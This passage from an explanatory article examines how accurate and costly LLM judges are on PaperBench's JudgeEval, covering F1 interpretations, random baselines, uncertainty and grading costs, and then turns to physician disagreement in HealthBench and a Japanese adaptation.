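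The invented paper's accuracy is 0.63, so this one paper reproduces all four of GPT-4o-mini's published figures. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training judges to choose between answers, shows the same effect, and its averaging method is known. *FairJudge* averages F1 over three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) and states that this F1 doesn't come from the averaged precision and recall. One weak model has a precision of 39.6, a recall of 30.3 and an F1 of 25.7, whereas the usual formula would give 34.3.

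JudgeEval's F1 could be either the F1 for "met" or the class-averaged F1, in both cases averaged over papers. Starace and colleagues don't say which. The difference is large for a weak judge. If half the criteria are met, a judge that marks every criterion as met has an F1 of 0.67 for "met" and a class-averaged F1 of 0.33. GPT-4o-mini's 0.59 would then be worse than that judge's score if it is the F1 for "met", but clearly better if it is the class-averaged F1.

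### What a coin would score

The random baseline offers a way to test the two readings, because its expected score is easy to work out. Call the pass rate *p*. If the baseline works like a fair coin, its precision for "met" is *p*, as explained earlier, and its recall is 0.5, since it passes half of the truly met criteria. Then:

F1 for "met" = 2 × *p* × 0.5 / (*p* + 0.5) = *p* / (*p* + 0.5)

The F1 for "not met" is the same with 1 − *p* in place of *p*. At several pass rates this gives:

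| Pass rate | F1 for "met" | F1 for "not met" | Class-averaged F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 35% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 65% | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

The other macro-F1 formula computes F1 from averaged precision and averaged recall. A judge that guessed by coin flip would score 0.50 on it at every pass rate. Opitz shows that the formula's chance level is always one divided by the number of classes.

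Running the calculation backwards turns the baseline's published scores into pass rates:

| Criteria | Published F1 of the baseline | Pass rate if F1 is for "met" | Pass rate if F1 is class-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.49 | 48% | 36% or 64% |
| Code Development | 0.45 | 41% | 20% or 80% |
| Execution | 0.48 | 46% | 30% or 70% |
| Result Match | 0.46 | 43% | 23% or 77% |

The pass rates in the third column are inconsistent. An attempt's overall pass rate is a weighted average of the rates for its three criterion types, so it can't be higher than all three, but the 48% in this column is. The rates in the last column are consistent. If the attempts met 80% of their Code Development criteria, 30% of Execution and 23% of Result Match, a rubric with RICE's mix of types would have an overall pass rate of about 54%, and at that rate a judge that flips a coin gets a class-averaged F1 of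 0.50. Replications with more working code than finished results would have pass rates like these.

That is only a hint, because noise in the baseline could account for most of the gaps between the types.

The real backends' scores are better evidence. The denominator of the F1 for "met", 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of criteria the judge passed plus the number the experts passed. Within one attempt, the overall F1 for "met" is therefore the average of the F1 scores for the three types, weighted by each type's denominator. o1-mini scores 0.67 on Code Development, 0.74 on Execution and 0.80 on Result Match, and 0.77 overall. An average of 0.77 would require Result Match to have about half the weight, even if Code Development had none. But Result Match makes up 13 of RICE's 361 criteria and 7% of the criteria in PaperBench as a whole.

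Class-averaged F1 over all criteria can be higher than the average of the F1 scores for each criterion type, as with the lazy judge's pooled score. If most code criteria are met and most result criteria are unmet, that difference raises a judge's score when the types are pooled but not when each is scored separately. For all five backends, overall F1 is 0.02 to 0.06 higher than the average of the per-type scores weighted by RICE's mix of types.

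I think class-averaged F1 is the more likely interpretation, but the argument isn't conclusive. The published scores are averages over five papers, so a paper with only a few criteria of one type could lower that type's average a lot while barely affecting the overall score.

The scoring code would settle the question, and the place to look is OpenAI's *Frontier Evals* repository. The code might call scikit-learn, a Python library, with the averaging option "macro". That option computes F1 for each class and then takes the mean, according to documentation by Arize, a company that makes software for evaluating models. Until someone checks the code, it's safer not to compare JudgeEval's 0.83 directly with F1 scores from other judge benchmarks.

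### How little five papers can separate

The judges' scores have no error bars. A reader might try to estimate them from the number of criteria. If each of the five papers had one attempt with 361 criteria, as RICE does, there would be 1,805 verdicts. With an accuracy of 0.83 and independent verdicts, the standard error would be √(0.83 × 0.17 / 1,805) = 0.009, and a 95% interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.85.

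The verdicts aren't independent, however, because one misread log or an unfamiliar programming style can cause many errors at once. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of criteria per paper and *ρ* measures how correlated errors are within a paper. It is 0 if the paper makes no difference and 1 if all verdicts on a paper are right or wrong together.

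Even a small *ρ* has a large effect. If *ρ* were 0.05, the divisor would be 1 + 360 × 0.05 = 19, and the 1,805 verdicts would carry as much information as 95 independent ones. The interval would widen to about 0.75–0.91. The 0.05 is hypothetical, but nothing about grading code makes it implausibly high.

Someone with the gold labels and the verdicts could estimate the uncertainty directly by resampling whole papers. This method, a cluster bootstrap, goes as follows:

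1. Draw five papers at random from the five, allowing repeats, so that some papers appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the attempts and criteria of each drawn paper together, and compute the task-averaged score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling individual criteria would be wrong here because it would treat them as independent. Resampling papers is still crude, since five papers give only 126 distinct samples when drawn with replacement, and the resulting interval tends to be too narrow.

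The same issue arises when averaging across whole benchmarks. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) tests judges on four sets of logs from AI agents and averages their F1 scores across the sets. A judge called JEV beats the language model GLM-5.2 by 2.7 points on the logs that both graded, with a bootstrap interval of 0.5 to 4.8. But JEV leads on only two of the four sets, by 7.9 and 16.2 points, and trails on the other two by 4.9 and 4.6.

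If the researchers had resampled whole sets, about one resample in sixteen would have contained only the two sets that GLM-5.2 won, so the interval would almost certainly have included zero. The narrow interval presumably comes from resampling logs within each set. It is evidence that JEV would win again on average with new logs from the same four sources, but only weak evidence about how JEV would do on logs from another source.

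For o1 and o3-mini, the comparison should be paired: take the difference between the two judges on each paper, then see how much the differences vary. This removes the part of the variation that comes from some papers being harder for both. Starace and colleagues don't publish scores per paper, so here are five invented differences, o1 minus o3-mini, that average 0.01:

+0.06, −0.04, +0.05, −0.03, +0.01

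Their standard deviation is 0.045, so the standard error of the mean is 0.045 / √5 = 0.020. With five papers, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, from about −0.05 to 0.07, so either judge could be better. For a lead of 0.01 to be distinguishable from zero, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.008, so o1 would need to beat o3-mini by nearly the same amount on every paper. Even if o1 won on all five papers, the result would not be conclusive, because one of two equally good judges would win all five 6% of the time.

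Rounding adds to the doubt about small gaps, since scores reported as 0.84 and 0.83 could be 0.836 and 0.834. The two published figures for o1-mini's overall F1 also differ by as much as the scores of o1 and o3-mini do. Larger gaps are more believable. For example, o1's lead of 0.11 over GPT-4o could vary across papers with a standard deviation of nearly 0.09, and the confidence interval would still exclude zero.

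Starace and colleagues say o1's advantage on Code Development and Execution may be noise. They chose o3-mini for PaperBench's main results because it costs far less to run, and o1's lead of 0.01 across five papers gave them little reason to pay more.

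## What each backend cost on JudgeEval

Starace and colleagues published the cost of every backend they tested, using OpenAI's prices on March 21, 2025. The costs below are for grading one attempt at one paper. The last column shows the cost of 60 gradings, because the researchers tested most of their agents with three runs on each of PaperBench's 20 papers.

| Grader | F1 | Cost per attempt | Cost of 60 attempts |
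|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.49 | $0 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 | $480 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | $3,960 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 | $4,320 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 | $7,200 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | $49,800 |
| Human expert | assumed perfect | $1,200 | $72,000 |

o3-mini is cheaper than both o1-mini and GPT-4o and has a higher F1 than either. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, so o3-mini dominates both. Someone who cared only about F1 and cost had no reason to use them. o3-mini also beats them on each of the three criterion types. Its lead of 0.05 over o1-mini might partly be noise, but even if the two were equally accurate, o3-mini would be slightly cheaper.

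That leaves GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and o1. Being undominated is only a weak recommendation, since the random baseline is free and therefore undominated too. GPT-4o-mini costs $8 and scores 0.10 higher than the random baseline. o3-mini costs $58 more than GPT-4o-mini and scores 0.24 higher.

### The price of o1's extra 0.01

o1 costs $764 more per attempt than o3-mini and scores 0.01 higher. Between GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, each 0.01 of F1 costs about $2.40. The last 0.01 therefore costs over 300 times as much, and with only five papers it may not be a real difference at all.

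If o1's advantage is real, its 0.01 higher accuracy would give about four more correct verdicts per attempt, since the average PaperBench rubric has 416 criteria. Each additional correct verdict would cost roughly $184. An expert paid $100 an hour who spends fifteen minutes on a criterion costs $25 per check. o3-mini gets 17% of its verdicts wrong, so an expert rechecking them at random would find a mistake about every six checks, for about $147. That is a little cheaper than upgrading to o1, but it excludes the time the expert needs to read the paper. Running o3-mini twice and rechecking only the verdicts that changed might find mistakes faster.

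### Where the money goes

On average, SimpleJudge uses about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per paper (a token is a word or part of a word). Multiplying these by OpenAI's list prices at the time gives roughly the published costs:

| Backend | Price per million tokens, input / output | Estimated cost | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.15 / $0.60 | $8.70 | $8 |
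| o3-mini | $1.10 / $4.40 | $63.80 | $66 |
| o1-mini | $1.10 / $4.40 | $63.80 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10.00 | $145 | $120 |
| o1 | $15.00 / $60.00 | $870 | $830 |

*Appendix A — Results*, published code from a project that collects ratings of research papers, lists the same prices for GPT-4o-mini. Starace and colleagues write that they used "o1 API pricing", but they must have used each model's own price, because otherwise o3-mini would have cost about as much as o1.

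The estimates don't match exactly because the token counts are averages and backends differ. GPT-4o, for example, has a smaller context window than o3-mini, so it can receive fewer files, and it doesn't produce long reasoning before it answers. Both differences would make it cheaper than the estimate.

The backend used an average of about 120,000 input tokens and 4,800 output tokens for each of the 416 criteria. The input is roughly the length of a novel, and each criterion is one yes-or-no question. Answering it costs about 16 cents with o3-mini and $2 with o1. An output token costs four times as much as an input token, but there are 25 times as many input tokens, so input makes up 86% of the estimated cost.

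The input is large because SimpleJudge sends the whole paper for every criterion, once to reach a verdict and again if the files need ranking. For an average rubric, it may send the same paper 832 times.

Caching could reduce this cost. A provider can store its processing of the start of a prompt and charge less for later prompts that begin with exactly the same text. SimpleJudge's prompts are well suited to this because both kinds open with fixed instructions, followed by the paper and the clarifications, and the criterion comes near the end of the verdict prompt.

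If the paper and clarifications take up 30,000 tokens, they would account for 60,000 of the 120,000 input tokens over the two calls. A half-price rate for repeated text would then cut the input cost by a quarter and lower o3-mini's estimated total from $64 to about $50. A 90% discount would lower it to about $39.

Caching could save more on small attempts. If all the files fit into the context window, the judge receives the same files for every Code Development and Execution criterion, so most of the prompt repeats. In larger attempts, the selected files change with the criterion, so the repeated part ends just before the files. Starace and colleagues' published costs are close to full price for every token, so they probably don't include savings from caching.

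### The $1,200 human

The human cost is based on an assumed 12 hours of work at a hypothetical $100 an hour. For an average rubric, 12 hours allows about 1.7 minutes per criterion, including the time to read the paper and the code. Some criteria are quick to grade, and one crashed script can settle hundreds at once, but 12 hours still seems low compared with the "tens of hours" that the researchers report elsewhere in the paper.

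Thirty hours would cost $3,000. Peng and colleagues' annotators, working on different material, needed about twelve minutes per requirement. At that pace, an average rubric would take 83 hours and cost $8,300. So a human grader probably cost several times the published figure, and even o1 may have been much cheaper than an expert.

The assumption that the expert is perfectly accurate is also untested. If a second expert's F1 were only 0.83, o3-mini would score at least as well at about an eighteenth of the expert's assumed price.

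### Grading compared with the attempts themselves

Starace and colleagues estimate that an agent using o1 cost $400 in API fees for a 12-hour attempt at one paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Grading those 20 attempts with o3-mini would add $1,320, about a sixth of the cost of the attempts. Grading them with o1 would add $16,600, about twice that cost. They also recommend running each agent several times because scores on the same paper vary widely, and each extra run must also be graded.

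Grading all 646 agent runs at $66 each would cost about $43,000, compared with $536,000 at o1's price. The actual cost was probably lower, because an attempt without a `reproduce.sh` script automatically scores zero on most types of criteria.

Agents have since become much cheaper to run, and grading can now cost more than the attempt. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 as the judge for the full benchmark in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*. They put the cost of an evaluation at about $832 for 20 papers, or $42 per paper. The wording is ambiguous, but this is probably for grading alone, because they report the agents' costs separately.

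Each attempt cost between $4.90 and $54.90, depending on the agent and its model. Attempts by the researchers' own system, AiScientist, cost $12.20 with one model and $15.67 with another, so grading them cost about three times as much as the attempts themselves. Chen and colleagues say this expense limits how often they can repeat the evaluation.

### Grading only the code

PaperBench Code-Dev reduces the cost of grading with o3-mini to about $10 per paper, a saving of 85%. It leaves out 56% of the criteria, so the ones it keeps must also cost less than average to grade. If the average costs for Code-Dev and the full benchmark cover the same papers, grading costs about 5 cents per code criterion and about 24 cents for each of the others. Starace and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may come from the logs and results files, which can be long and aren't given to the judge for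 code criteria.

In *ReproAgent*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide a rough check on the $10 figure. They built a system that writes code from papers, ran it on all 20 papers with two models, and recorded how many tokens the judge used in code-only grading. The judge used an average of 12.9 million tokens per paper for code by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.2 million for code by Gemini 3 Flash, which would cost about $14 and $7 at o3-mini's input price. Claude's repositories had twice as many files on average, which may explain much of the gap.

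However, some of the Gemini counts look incomplete. One paper has 403 code criteria, and the judge supposedly used 613,700 tokens on it, or about 1,500 per criterion, which is too few to include the paper. Gemini's true average for code is therefore probably higher than 6.2 million tokens.

The cost also varies widely by paper, which the averages don't show. For Claude's code, the judge used between 2.2 million and 37.4 million tokens per paper, so a budget based on one or two papers could be badly wrong.

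The main drawback of code-only grading, besides the judge's lower accuracy on code, is that it measures something different from the full benchmark. For o1, Starace and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.48 between Code-Dev and full-benchmark scores. They describe Code-Dev as a preliminary, noisy indication of how an agent would do on PaperBench.

### Merging criteria

The other cheap method keeps all three types of criteria but asks the judge fewer questions. Starace and colleagues tried an experimental version of SimpleJudge that cuts off the rubric tree at a chosen depth. It combines everything below each node at that depth into one long criterion, and the judge gives the group a score between 0 and 1 instead of passing or failing each part.

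The researchers tested cutting the tree with o3-mini on `rice/0`, the JudgeEval attempt at the RICE paper, grading it three times. With the tree cut at depth 3, the replication score was close to that from full grading, at a tenth of the cost. If the same saving held for an average paper, grading would cost about $6.60, less than with GPT-4o-mini.

Most of the saving must come from sending the paper and the files to the backend fewer times. The researchers attribute it to the judge writing fewer output tokens, but even removing all the output would cut the cost by only about 14%.

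A single attempt is very little evidence, and the researchers mention without details that the method was unsatisfactory in other cases. The comparison is also weak because it uses only the total score, in which opposite errors can cancel out. Merging brings back the risk of halo effects within a group.

A better test could compare the judge's score for each merged group with the score calculated from JudgeEval's human gold labels. The researchers expect merging to work better as models improve. If it does, it would reduce the cost of grading and the work of writing detailed rubrics.

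### The judges in use since then

No one seems to have published results for later backends on OpenAI's JudgeEval data, and researchers who use PaperBench, the benchmark by Starace and colleagues, have chosen very different judges. Inspect Evals, a public collection of benchmark code, includes an unfinished version of PaperBench. As of December 2025, its instructions still used the January 2025 version of o3-mini as the judge. The instructions advise users to keep the same judge when comparing agents. The judge code works only with OpenAI models because it uses OpenAI's token-counting software.

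GPT-5.4, which Chen and colleagues use, is much newer than any backend in the JudgeEval table and probably more accurate, but its F1 on JudgeEval is unknown. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) grades only the code criteria, because the full version is expensive, and uses GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On JudgeEval, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.59 for code, the lowest of the five backends.

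A weak judge shrinks the measured differences between agents, even when it grades all of them. Suppose a judge correctly passes 60% of met criteria and correctly fails 60% of unmet ones. If one agent meets 50% of the criteria and another meets 30%, the judge would give them scores of 50% and 46%. The real gap of 20 points would shrink to 4, which a researcher could easily mistake for noise.

*Idea2Plan*, a newer paper, tested judges on research plans, and GPT-5 had the highest F1, 0.937. The paper calls GPT-4.1-mini the most cost-effective option, though the researchers used o4-mini for their own grading. All the models were too lenient, with more wrongful passes than wrongful fails. The 0.937 can't be compared with o3-mini's 0.83, because a plan is far shorter than a code repository and the criteria are different.

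*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) found that three open-weight models agreed with human pass/fail decisions on 200 graded proofs about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, for as little as a hundredth of the cost. A sample of 200 could miss a difference of several percentage points, though. The judges also had a correct proof to compare against, whereas SimpleJudge has only the paper and must work out what correct code would look like.

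Rerunning JudgeEval would show whether cheap models can now grade code repositories as well. With one attempt per paper, testing a backend at o3-mini's 2025 price would cost about $330.

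## HealthBench and physicians who disagree

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025, a month after JudgeEval came out. HealthBench tests how well language models answer health questions, and it includes a judge benchmark in which at least two physicians graded every item. Its data therefore show how often experts disagree about the same criterion, which JudgeEval's published results don't.

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that a model must answer. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build it, and its rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples: stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections earns 7 points, and recommending a double dose of warfarin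 (a blood thinner) after a missed one loses 8.

### Scoring a judge against every physician

Most of the criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria" apply to many, and the judge test uses only these. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data as 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. In total, 186 physicians gave 60,896 grades. About 94% of the cases have exactly two grades, and the rest have up to five.

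The test compares the judge's verdict with each physician's grade separately, instead of merging the grades into one gold label per case. It then computes class-averaged F1 over all the comparisons. When two physicians disagree, the verdict matches exactly one of them.

Arora and colleagues, who built HealthBench, reported a score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the best judge in their test according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 randomly drawn cases with 6,200 grades, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.707.

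The physicians' own score comes from comparing their grades in pairs, counting each pair twice so that each physician's grade serves once as the gold label. Agnoli and colleagues report a score of 0.681, so GPT-4.1 agreed with a physician slightly more than two physicians agreed with each other.

HealthBench groups its conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and context seeking (asking the user for missing information). Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) write in *Health-SCORE* that GPT-4.1 matched or beat the average physician on five themes, ranked in the top half of physicians on six, and was never in the bottom third. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* reports that the judge's scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, and Borgohain and Mariathas give almost the same range, 0.57 to 0.73, for physicians compared with one another.

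These results cover only the 34 shared criteria. When Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, 85% of the 41,180 criteria were specific to one conversation. The judge test contains no criteria of that kind, so it doesn't directly measure how accurately GPT-4.1 graded them.

### A judge that always answers "met"

Overall, 77% of the physicians' grades were "met". A judge that marked every criterion "met" without reading the reply would therefore match 77 of every 100 grades. It would have 77 true positives, 23 false positives and no true or false negatives. Its F1 for "met" would be 2 × 77 / (2 × 77 + 23) = 0.87, a high score. Its F1 for "not met" would be 0, because it would never give that grade.

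Two other judges that ignore the reply are useful for comparison, one that flips a fair coin and one that answers "met" at random 77% of the time:

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for "met" | F1 for "not met" | Class-averaged F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| "Met" 77% of the time | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

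Accuracy and F1 for "met" both rank the judge that always answers "met" first. Class-averaged F1 ranks it last, and balanced accuracy gives all three judges 0.50, the score for guessing. The judge in the last row, which guesses "met" at the same rate as the physicians, scores 0.50 on class-averaged F1 whatever that rate is. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* uses 0.50 as its lower bound. GPT-4.1's 0.709 is only 0.209 above that bound, so it is less impressive than it might seem.

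Real judges run into the same problem. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, tested five models on 6,853 HealthBench cases before choosing a judge for a medical assistant for midwives in Zanzibar. These are the results, in percent, for the cases on which the physicians agreed:

| Judge | All cases | Cases labelled "met" | Cases labelled "not met" | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
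| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7 | 96.3 | 44.6 | 70.5 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4 | 92.9 | 55.3 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| gpt-5-mini | 79.1 | 80.7 | 69.5 | 75.1 |
| gpt-5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 81.9 | 76.0 |

Three of the five models agreed with the physicians less often than the judge that always answers "met" did. Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement, but it passed more than half of the replies that physicians failed. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b partly because its pass rate was the closest to the physicians' 77%.

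### How much two physicians agree

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They gave the same grade on the other 77.5%, which is barely more often than the always-"met" judge matches a physician. The class-averaged F1 for pairs of physicians can be worked out from the pass rate *p* and the disagreement rate *d*. Because each pair counts in both directions, there are as many false positives as false negatives, and the formulas simplify:

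F1 for "met" = 1 − *d* / (2*p*) = 1 − 0.225 / 1.54 = 0.85

F1 for "not met" = 1 − *d* / (2(1 − *p*)) = 1 − 0.225 / 0.46 = 0.51

The mean is 0.68, in line with the 0.681 that Agnoli and colleagues report. (The calculation treats every case as having two graders, which is nearly true.)

With pairs counted this way, each F1 is also a probability. If one physician marks a criterion "met", there is an 85% chance that the other does too, but the chance of agreement falls to 51% if the first marks it "not met". Physicians therefore agree less often about failures, which are the most important thing for a benchmark to detect.

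### What explains the disagreement

Borgohain and Mariathas tested many possible explanations for the disagreement. The theme of a case matters somewhat. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases about context seeking and 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, but on only 19.2% of those about hedging, meaning how a reply expresses uncertainty.

Leaving out the grades of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably, and physicians didn't seem to agree more within their own specialty, though the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they graded. Criteria that call for a value judgment caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones. A model given the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance.

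Missing information had the clearest effect. A separate group of physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only medical questions without a settled answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

So physicians can agree on how a reply should handle an open medical question. They disagree more when the user hasn't supplied enough information, perhaps because each physician makes different assumptions about what's missing. But these labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

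Part of the other 97% is chance, because whether two physicians disagree depends partly on which two were picked. If physicians in general were split evenly on a case, two picked at random would still agree half the time. Even a perfect measure of how contentious a case is would therefore predict a particular pair's disagreement poorly.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 15.8% of the variation in grades to the criterion and 2.4% to the physician. They treat the remaining 81.8%, the paper's most prominent number, as case-by-case noise in the physicians' judgment, but it also includes real differences between good and bad replies because their model has no term for the case itself.

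A rough correction starts from the variance of the grades, which is 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177 at a pass rate of 77%. Disagreement within cases contributes half the disagreement rate, or 0.1125, which is 64% of that variance. After the 2.4% for physicians is subtracted, disagreement is still the largest part, at about 61 of the 81.8 points. The other 21 are differences between replies that the physicians agreed on.

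No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their earlier verdict only 53% of the time.

### Which grade is correct?

A gold label is supposed to be the right answer, but with two graders a disagreement is a tie. For more than a fifth of HealthBench's cases, someone has to decide what counts as correct, and researchers have done this in different ways:

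- OpenAI's own scoring counts every grade, so even an ideal judge loses points on tied cases.
- Inspect Evals compares the judge with the physicians' majority. Its documentation doesn't say what happens to ties.
- Ren's agreement figures leave out the cases on which physicians disagreed. That makes the labels more reliable but removes the hardest cases, and it raises the pass rate from 77% to 85%.
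- Other researchers ask a further physician, or a panel, to settle each disagreement.

A judge could score 1.0 under any of the last three methods, but not under the first. Scores from the same data are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same method.

Agreement between two physicians doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Suppose that every case has a right answer and that each physician independently gets it wrong with the same probability *e*. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so 2*e*(1 − *e*) = 0.225, and *e* is about 0.13. The true pass rate would then have to be about 86% for the physicians' pass rate to be 77%.

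Wrong "not met" grades would then make up 0.86 × 0.13 = 11% of all grades. Since only 23% of grades are "not met", nearly half of the individual "not met" grades would be wrong. Even where both physicians marked "not met", about one label in eight would be wrong. These figures depend on a very simple model, whereas real mistakes probably cluster in hard cases, and some cases may have no right answer. But the figures show that a modest error rate can make a large share of the rarer class's labels wrong.

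### The Japanese version

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (November 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese healthcare. They wrote down how they would choose a judge before comparing candidates, which protects against picking a metric or margin because it favours a preferred model.

For the gold labels, two physicians graded one existing model reply in each case. The researchers' group, which included physicians, then settled the disagreements and any criteria whose wording had changed. This produced 997 labels from 77 cases, 48% of them "met". The rule for choosing a judge was:

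1. Rank the candidates by class-averaged F1 against the gold labels, with the physicians' agreement with each other as a reference line.
2. Treat a candidate as no worse than the best if the 95% interval for the difference between them stays above −0.03, resampling whole cases.
3. Among those candidates, prefer a model that runs on the laboratory's own computers, then the cheapest commercial one.
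4. Exclude any judge with too many unreadable or cut-off answers, or whose verdicts agree across three repeated gradings less than 90% of the time.

If a judge came from the same developer as a model it was grading, the researchers would also report that model's rank under a second judge.

| Judge | Class-averaged F1 | 95% interval for difference from best | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
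| Qwen3.8-27B, no thinking | 0.851 | – | own hardware |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | −0.024 to 0.022 | $5.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | 0.847 | −0.025 to 0.016 | $1.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low thinking | 0.846 | −0.026 to 0.016 | $0.84 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, medium thinking | 0.825 | −0.048 to −0.003 | own hardware |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | 0.824 | −0.050 to −0.006 | $2.26 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, low thinking | 0.820 | −0.054 to −0.010 | own hardware |
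| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low thinking | 0.820 | −0.057 to −0.007 | $2.23 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | −0.086 to −0.026 | $1.11 |
| Two physicians with each other | 0.756 | – | – |

The rule selected Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, with its thinking mode turned off. The cheaper Gemini setting became the second judge. The top four rows are effectively tied, because the gap between them is smaller than the spread across Qwen's three repeated gradings (0.852, 0.848 and 0.845). Turning on thinking made Qwen slightly worse and did not help Claude Sonnet.

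All nine candidates were stricter than the gold labels. Qwen's scores for whole replies were 0.05 too low on average, and GPT-6.1-Sol's were 0.22 too low. Ren similarly found that gpt-5's pass rate was almost 19 points below the physicians'. In both tests, the strictest model had the lowest overall agreement with the physicians' labels.

The Japanese physicians' F1 of 0.756 is higher than the 0.68 for HealthBench, even though they gave the same grade slightly less often (75.6% of the time, compared with 77.5% in HealthBench). Their F1 is higher because nearly half of the criteria were met, so neither class was rare. With a disagreement rate of 24.4% and a pass rate of 48%, the formulas above give 0.75 for "met" and 0.76 for "not met". F1 between experts depends on the pass rate, just as a judge's F1 does.

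### Did the judges beat the physicians?

All nine candidate judges scored above 0.756, but their scores aren't directly comparable with the physicians' scores. The judges were scored against labels from which the disagreements had been removed, while each physician was scored against another physician, who could also be wrong.

Hisada and colleagues also report how well the two sets of physicians' grades match the final labels, with scores of 0.858 and 0.898. On this comparison, the best judge scores 0.851, slightly below both.

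That comparison is unfair in the other direction, because the physicians helped to make the labels. When the two agreed, their shared grade normally became the label, so both matched it, and when they disagreed, one of them still did. With a disagreement rate of 0.244, each would match about 1 − 0.244/2 = 88% of the labels on average, however good their judgment was. That is close to 0.878, the mean of 0.858 and 0.898. A fair comparison would need a physician whose grades weren't used to make the labels.

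The English data allow a more equal comparison. Fifty-two of the cases also appear in HealthBench's original judge test, with 852 physician grades. Scored against each of those grades, the judges reached 0.667 to 0.674, below the physicians' 0.728 with one another. GPT-4.1 had scored slightly above the physicians on the full data. The overlap is small and the researchers give no interval for the gap, so this isn't strong evidence that the newer judges are worse, but it does show that their lead of almost 0.10 in Japanese can't be taken at face value.

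Zhao and colleagues used a fairer design. They scored each physician against the other two, so no physician's own grades were part of the reference. To meet their standard, the judge had to score at least as high as the lower quartile of the physicians or have a 95% interval that included the physicians' average.

### Physician agreement as a ceiling

Many researchers treat agreement between experts as the highest score a judge can reasonably get. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the physicians' disagreement automatically limits the score, and that this probably explains GPT-4.1's 0.709 more than a weakness of the model does.

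Disagreement among physicians does limit a judge's score, but the limit is considerably higher than GPT-4.1's 0.709. With two grades per case, a judge that matched the physicians wherever they agreed and marked every tied case "not met" would score about 0.86, the highest score possible. No judge could know in advance which cases would be tied, so a realistic limit is lower. In the simple model above, where each physician is wrong 13% of the time, a judge that always gave the true answer would match 87% of the grades and have a class-averaged F1 of 0.78.

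The same model shows why a judge could score above the physicians' 0.68. A perfect judge would disagree with a physician only when the physician was wrong, while two physicians can disagree because of an error by either one. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study in which models had an F1 of 67% on a task where humans had 57%.

Scoring higher than the experts doesn't prove that a judge is an expert, though. The same paper found that models outperformed humans on items with uncertain labels but did much worse than humans on items with clear labels. If the labels are noisy enough, a good grader and a mediocre one get similar scores.

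*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that, under one condition, a model's agreement with imperfect human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy. For met/not-met grades, the model must be right more than half the time on the items that the humans got wrong. A judge that shares the physicians' misconceptions would fail this condition, and its agreement with them would overstate its accuracy.

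### Physician agreement as a warning about the criteria

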